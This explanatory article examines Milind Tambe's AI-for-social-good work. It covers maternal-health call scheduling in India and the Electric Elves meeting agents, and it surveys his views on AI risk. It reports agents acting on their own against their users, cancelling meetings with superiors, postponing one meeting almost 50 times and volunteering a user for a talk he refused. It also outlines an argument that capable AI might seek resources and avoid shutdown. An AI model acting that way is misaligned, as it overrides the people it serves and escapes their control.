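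The birth-weight question has a further problem. The paper's table lists the correct answers as 2.5 and "more than 2.5", evidently in kilograms. A mother who accurately reported 2.3 would therefore have scored zero, because her baby was below 2.5 kilograms, the level under which doctors class a birth weight as low. In both groups, 99 percent of mothers said they knew the weight. The result therefore seems to reflect how heavy the babies were, although Google and the researchers present it as showing how well mothers kept track of their babies' weight.

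Google also reports that the women were 28 percent more likely to take calcium, but the scores in the table give 25 percent. The higher figure comes from *Beyond Listenership*, which doesn't explain the difference. Rounding is a likely cause. Scores with two decimals reproduce all three of the paper's headline percentages exactly, and for calcium those scores would be 0.25 and 0.32. These don't match the scores in the table, so the headline figure probably came from a slightly different version of the data. With either set of scores, the gain is six or seven women in every hundred.

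The analysis may have overstated the benefit of the calls. Of the 4,495 women on the call list, 3,469 answered, and the researchers surveyed only women from that group. The comparison list still included women who would not have answered, and women who answer a health worker's call may also be more likely to take their tablets. The researchers paired women with nearly equal Whittle indices and compared only those who had answered the survey call, which should reduce this bias but can't remove it. An earlier study by the group included the women who never answered and found encouraging but inconclusive trends.

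The researchers also chose to base their findings on the first two cohorts. The third, with 12,582 women, showed no significant difference. They say this is because its members already listened more, so the calls could add less. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The trial gives good evidence that the calls increased listening, but only weak evidence that they changed what women did.

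### How many women did SAHELI reach, and why did it end?

ARMMAN began using the system, named SAHELI after the Hindi word for a female friend, in April 2022. A 2023 paper by the group reported that it had reached about 100,000 women and was on track to serve 1 million by the end of that year. It fell well short, with Verma and colleagues putting the total at over 350,000 for a project that lasted until the summer of 2025. *Beyond Listenership* already gives 350,000 for the period up to 2024, so the system seems to have added few women after that. Tambe and Taneja use the same number for all mMitra participants, so it probably counts everyone the system could have picked, and far fewer women would have received a call.

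Neither the retrospective nor ARMMAN's reports explain why the project ended, but the reports do show that the service around it was changing. ARMMAN's *Impact Report* (2025) for April to June 2024 already counts mMitra's 3 million women as reached "in previous years". ARMMAN's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026) says that in Mumbai mMitra "has evolved into MaMitra", a service run with the city's public hospitals that concentrates on high-risk pregnancies and enrolled 24,450 women that year. SAHELI may have stopped because a hospital service that selects women by medical risk has less need for a system that ranks a huge list by the value of a phone call. The weak survey results are a less likely reason, since ARMMAN and Google both promoted them.

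### Kilkari: the right time to call

The group's other project with ARMMAN was for Kilkari, a much larger service that ARMMAN runs with India's health ministry. Kilkari also sends weekly recorded messages and has more than 10 million registered mothers. It calls at random times and tries up to nine times per message, but about 23 percent of women are not reached. Women who hear too little of the messages for six weeks in a row can be dropped from the service.

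Kilkari had less detailed information about its users than mMitra, according to Business Today's *How AI is revolutionising maternal health* (2025), so the group had to rely on when women picked up the phone. In *Learning to Call* (2025), Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues divided the day into seven two-hour slots. It is hard to infer one woman's habits from a few calls. The algorithm therefore assumes that a small number of common patterns explain most women's preferences, and it fills in missing information about each woman using data from others who behave like her.

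They tested it in two districts of Odisha, in eastern India, in early 2025. Both groups received calls at random times for three weeks. For the next two weeks the algorithm chose the times for one group. Women in that group answered 46.3 percent of calls, compared with 44.8 percent in the other (*p* = 0.0006). Their answer rate had already been half a percentage point higher during the first three weeks, so the algorithm added about one point.

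Google's post describes a pilot with about 17,500 participants and improvements of "up to 12%" in some time slots. The published analysis covers the 12,906 women who did not drop out. The 12 percent is a relative gain in the 4:45 to 6:45 p.m. slot, where the answer rate was 36.0 percent compared with 32.2 percent. That figure also excludes the women who answered most and least often, who made up nearly half of each group. Only one other slot showed a significant improvement.

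A gain of one point is still worth having in a programme of this size, because choosing a better time requires no attention from health workers. Sharing information between women also seems to matter, since the researchers estimated that calling each woman at the time that had worked best for her so far would have done worse than calling at random. But the pilot did little for the women Kilkari fails to reach. Over the two weeks, 6.6 percent of women in the algorithm's group never answered, compared with 7.0 percent in the other group.

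ARMMAN planned to expand the scheme in 2025–26, according to its *Impact Report* (2025) for October to December 2024. An undated page, ARMMAN's *mMitra*, says that Google DeepMind's models for Kilkari are waiting for the health ministry's approval. There is no sign that the expansion took place. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2025) for July to September 2025 lists press coverage of the pilot but no new districts, and its *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 does not mention the project. The 2026 report's section on innovation is about chatbots, including one for mothers that had grown from 20 users to over 6,500.

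### Newer work

Tambe's group has also applied the restless bandit in other settings. In a 2025 paper with Niclas Boehmer and others, he used it for maternal care in Uganda, where the scarce resource is monitoring of mothers' vital signs. The problem has the same structure as in Mumbai, because a mother's condition changes whether or not anyone is monitoring her. The stakes are higher, because a wrong choice could delay staff in noticing an emergency.

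SAHELI's model gives every woman's listening the same weight, and a health worker who wanted to favour a particular group would need a programmer to change it. In 2024 the group proposed a "decision-language model", which uses a large language model to let the people who run a programme change the restless bandit's priorities more easily. The group also developed a method for sharing calls fairly between groups of women, and reports that in tests on real health data it made the allocation much more equal without reducing the overall benefit. Verma and colleagues describe the Uganda and language-model projects as research that grew out of SAHELI, and report no field trials of either.

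## What has he said and written about the dangers of AI?

Tambe has published much more about stopping software agents from making harmful mistakes than about whether AI threatens humanity. He did most of this research in the early 2000s, after his group at USC's Information Sciences Institute gave its members software assistants that began cancelling the wrong meetings.

### What the Electric Elves got wrong

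In the project, called Electric Elves, each researcher had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch, posted its user's location on a web page and put the user forward to give research talks. The Fridays coordinated with each other through STEAM, the teamwork model from the helicopter simulations. But each Friday also acted for a person, who usually knew better than the program whether he would make it to a meeting but might not answer when it asked. Friday therefore needed adjustable autonomy, the ability to decide when to act by itself and when to hand a decision to a person.

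The first version learned from examples. Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each situation and what its user wanted done, and asked whether it could make such decisions alone in future. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what happened next. Once Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited for an answer indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The group then made it act alone if no answer came within five minutes, and other things went wrong:

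- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
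- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give.

The researchers concluded that a single, rigid handover was the wrong design. In its place they had Friday plan a sequence of steps in advance, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting if he doesn't reply, asking again and finally deciding by itself. The value of a decision made at time *t* is

*EQ*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)

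where *EQ* is the expected quality of the decision, including the cost of a possible mistake, and *W* is what it has cost the team to wait until then. Friday weights this value by the chance that an answer comes at each moment, adds up the results for each plan and picks the plan with the highest total.

Suppose a meeting is about to start and Friday has to tell the others whether its user is coming. A correct answer earns 10 points and a mistake loses 30. Friday is right 80 percent of the time, so deciding at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 points. The user is always right, but there is only a 60 percent chance that he will reply within five minutes. If he does, the time the others spend waiting deducts 2 points on average. If he doesn't, it deducts 5, and Friday must decide anyway. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (2 − 5), or 3.6 points. Friday could also postpone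 the meeting by 15 minutes. That loses 3 points, but nobody sits waiting and the chance of a reply in time rises to 90 percent.

| Plan | Value if a mistake costs 30 | Value if a mistake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2 | 7 |
| Ask, then decide if there is no reply in five minutes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Postpone and ask, then decide if there is still no reply | 6.2 | 6.7 |

When mistakes are expensive, Friday should buy time for its user to answer. When they are cheap, it should go ahead by itself.

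Scerri and colleagues made similar calculations for real meetings. For a small meeting with the user in his office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking first and then deciding scored 41.9, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. If the user was away from the department, waiting indefinitely scored about −60 million. The scores depend on the researchers' own estimates, including an average reply time of five minutes at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. The large negative scores come from their assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. The scores are better evidence for the ranking of the plans than for the size of the gaps between them.

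The group used a Markov decision process to choose among plans while the user moved around. This is a standard model for planning a series of actions with uncertain results. They also barred Friday from postponing the same meeting more than three times.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and their Fridays usually made at least half of those changes on their own. After the redesign, the agents did not repeat any of the four mistakes. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the redesign fixed the faults the group knew about, but the users came from the research group, and the researchers had no objective measure of whether a decision was the best one.

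The agents also affected people in ways the calculation left out. Users felt they had less privacy because their location was always on the web, and they worried about the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch. Some began arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues later returned to the project's lessons about privacy and social norms in the office in *Electric Elves* (2008).

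### A version of Asimov's first law

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to turn this law into something a program can follow. They asked how to define harm, how an agent could avoid it without an impossible amount of computation, what the agent should do when its goals conflict with people's safety, and when it should stop a person from harming herself.

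David Pynadath and Tambe replied with *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2002). They warned that autonomous agents risk "potentially great harm to humans who interact with these agents", and argued that users want safety guarantees beyond the agent's own judgment of the best plan. An agent that only weighs harms against benefits can't give such a guarantee, because it will risk a terrible outcome if the chance is small enough. For example, a one in a thousand chance of a disaster scored at minus 1,000 points lowers a plan's value by only one point.

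Pynadath and Tambe therefore let people set constraints that the agent must obey no matter what it could gain by breaking them. A user can forbid a situation or an action in a particular situation, and can require a situation or an action. Any plan the agent adopts must have zero probability of reaching a forbidden situation and must be certain to reach a required one. Some users of the Electric Elves forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others barred it from acting alone in certain situations. A user might do this for when he is in his office at the start of a meeting, because he knows he will always answer then.

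If the constraints rule out everything the agent could do in some situation, that situation is also forbidden, and so is any earlier action that might lead to it. Pynadath and Tambe modified the standard planning method to work this way and proved the new method correct.

The proof applies to the program's model of the world. If the model omits a way of getting into a forbidden situation, or Friday's sensors put the user in the wrong building, the agent can break a constraint without detecting it. The user also has to describe the harm in terms that the program tracks. This is easy for a meeting at noon, but nobody could enter "do not injure anyone" into Friday's settings. The method therefore offers a way to enforce a rule against harm once someone has written it precisely, but the user still has to answer Weld and Etzioni's question about how to define harm.

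Tambe and four colleagues, including Schurr and Varakantham, took up that difficulty in a second paper. *Asimovian Multiagents* (2007) applied Asimov's first two laws to teams of people and agents (the second law tells robots to obey human orders unless this would break the first). They noted that "harm" is very abstract and needs a concrete meaning in each system. Their main concern was uncertainty, since an agent and the person giving it orders may both lack the full facts. They argued that the agent must then detect and resolve this uncertainty while still obeying the laws.

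A 2015 survey of possible responses to catastrophic risks from advanced AI lists the 2002 paper among works critical of Asimov's laws. That description doesn't fit very well, because Pynadath and Tambe were trying to make the first law workable. One citation in a long list is little evidence that the paper influenced AI safety research.

### What he said in 2014 and 2016

In the 2014 MIRI interview about patrols, Luke Muehlhauser also asked about the Asimov papers, which he had heard Tambe discussed in a course at USC. Tambe said the course used Asimov's stories and *Star Trek* clips mainly to introduce undergraduates to standard ideas such as game theory. He had developed it with his former student Emma Bowring and last taught it in 2010. He called the Asimov research "a fascinating thread" but said his group had not pursued it beyond the two papers. "It would be a great idea to push that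 direction more though," he added.

The remark supports more research on agents that obey safety constraints. Muehlhauser did not ask whether machines might become more intelligent than people or escape human control, and Tambe did not bring it up.

The closest thing to a published view from Tambe on the dangers of AI is in an October 2016 article by Tillmann on USC's website, about the opening of the USC Center for AI in Society. It begins with two scenarios. In one, robots take over factory work, then office work, then the most highly trained jobs, and the economy collapses. In the other, robots become more intelligent than people and subjugate them. Tillmann writes that Tambe thinks these visions "miss the mark" and believes AI has far more potential for good than for evil.

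Both statements are Tillmann's paraphrase. The direct quotations from Tambe are about the new centre and the uses of AI, such as "There is a very important opportunity here to really harness AI for social good." Tambe may well have said something close to the paraphrase, but it is unclear from the article how strongly he put it, what reasons he gave, or whether he meant the near future or all time. The article is also a university's announcement of its own new centre, which gives a writer good reason to include gloomy visions that the centre can be presented as answering.

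### Expert panels

A month earlier, Tambe had been on the 17-member panel that produced *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence about how AI might change a typical North American city. Etzioni, who had helped write the 1994 call to arms, was also a member. The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had developed machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. It added that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible".

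The panel took the threat to jobs more seriously. It expected AI to replace some human labour, and it wanted researchers and policymakers to make sure society shares the economic benefits broadly. It also called for more expertise about AI in government and more money for research on fairness, security and privacy. But it warned that public fear could slow AI down or drive it underground, which would also hold back work on safety. Seventeen people wrote the report together, so it is weak evidence of what Tambe himself thought about any one of these points.

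One reason to worry about losing control of AI is that a sufficiently capable program might work against people without any malice or wish to rule, because it can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Good behaviour in tests offers limited reassurance, because the program may later face situations the tests did not cover. The Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was harmless because it controlled only a calendar, but it shows how a program can follow its rule correctly and still do something its users don't want.

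The panel's reassurance also depended partly on the state of AI in 2016. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. People give these agents their goals, so they are not quite the machines the panel had in mind, but they are much closer than anything available in 2016.

AAAI lists Tambe among those who met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009 for its study of AI's long-term effects on society, which covered the possibility that machines might match or surpass human intelligence. That study was the model for the Stanford project.

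It is unconfirmed whether Tambe served on the AAAI's more recent panel. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), Francesca Rossi, then the association's president, chaired the panel of 24 experienced researchers, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Its report (AAAI, 2025) has separate chapters on ethics and safety, AI for social good, and artificial general intelligence.

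### The views he states most often

There is no known statement by Tambe from 2025 or 2026 on regulation, a pause in AI development or the risks of highly advanced AI, and he is not known to have signed an open letter on these subjects. He works at Google DeepMind, which develops some of the most advanced AI systems. Neither his employment there nor the lack of known statements shows what he thinks about these questions.

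When he speaks about AI for social good, he usually discusses how to run a project. He favours partnerships with local organisations, such as ARMMAN in Mumbai or Safe Place for Youth in Los Angeles, which know the people concerned and will use the result. He recommends teams that mix disciplines, and founded his USC centre with a professor of social work. He also argues for methods that work with modest data and computing power, since a non-profit may have little of either.

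Another of his principles is that AI should assist health workers, not replace them. In the Mumbai project, the program chose whom to phone and a health worker made the call. In 2014 he described a similar division of labour for security, telling MIRI that software should take over complex scheduling so that people could concentrate on "actually physically providing security". The software does replace some human planning in this arrangement.
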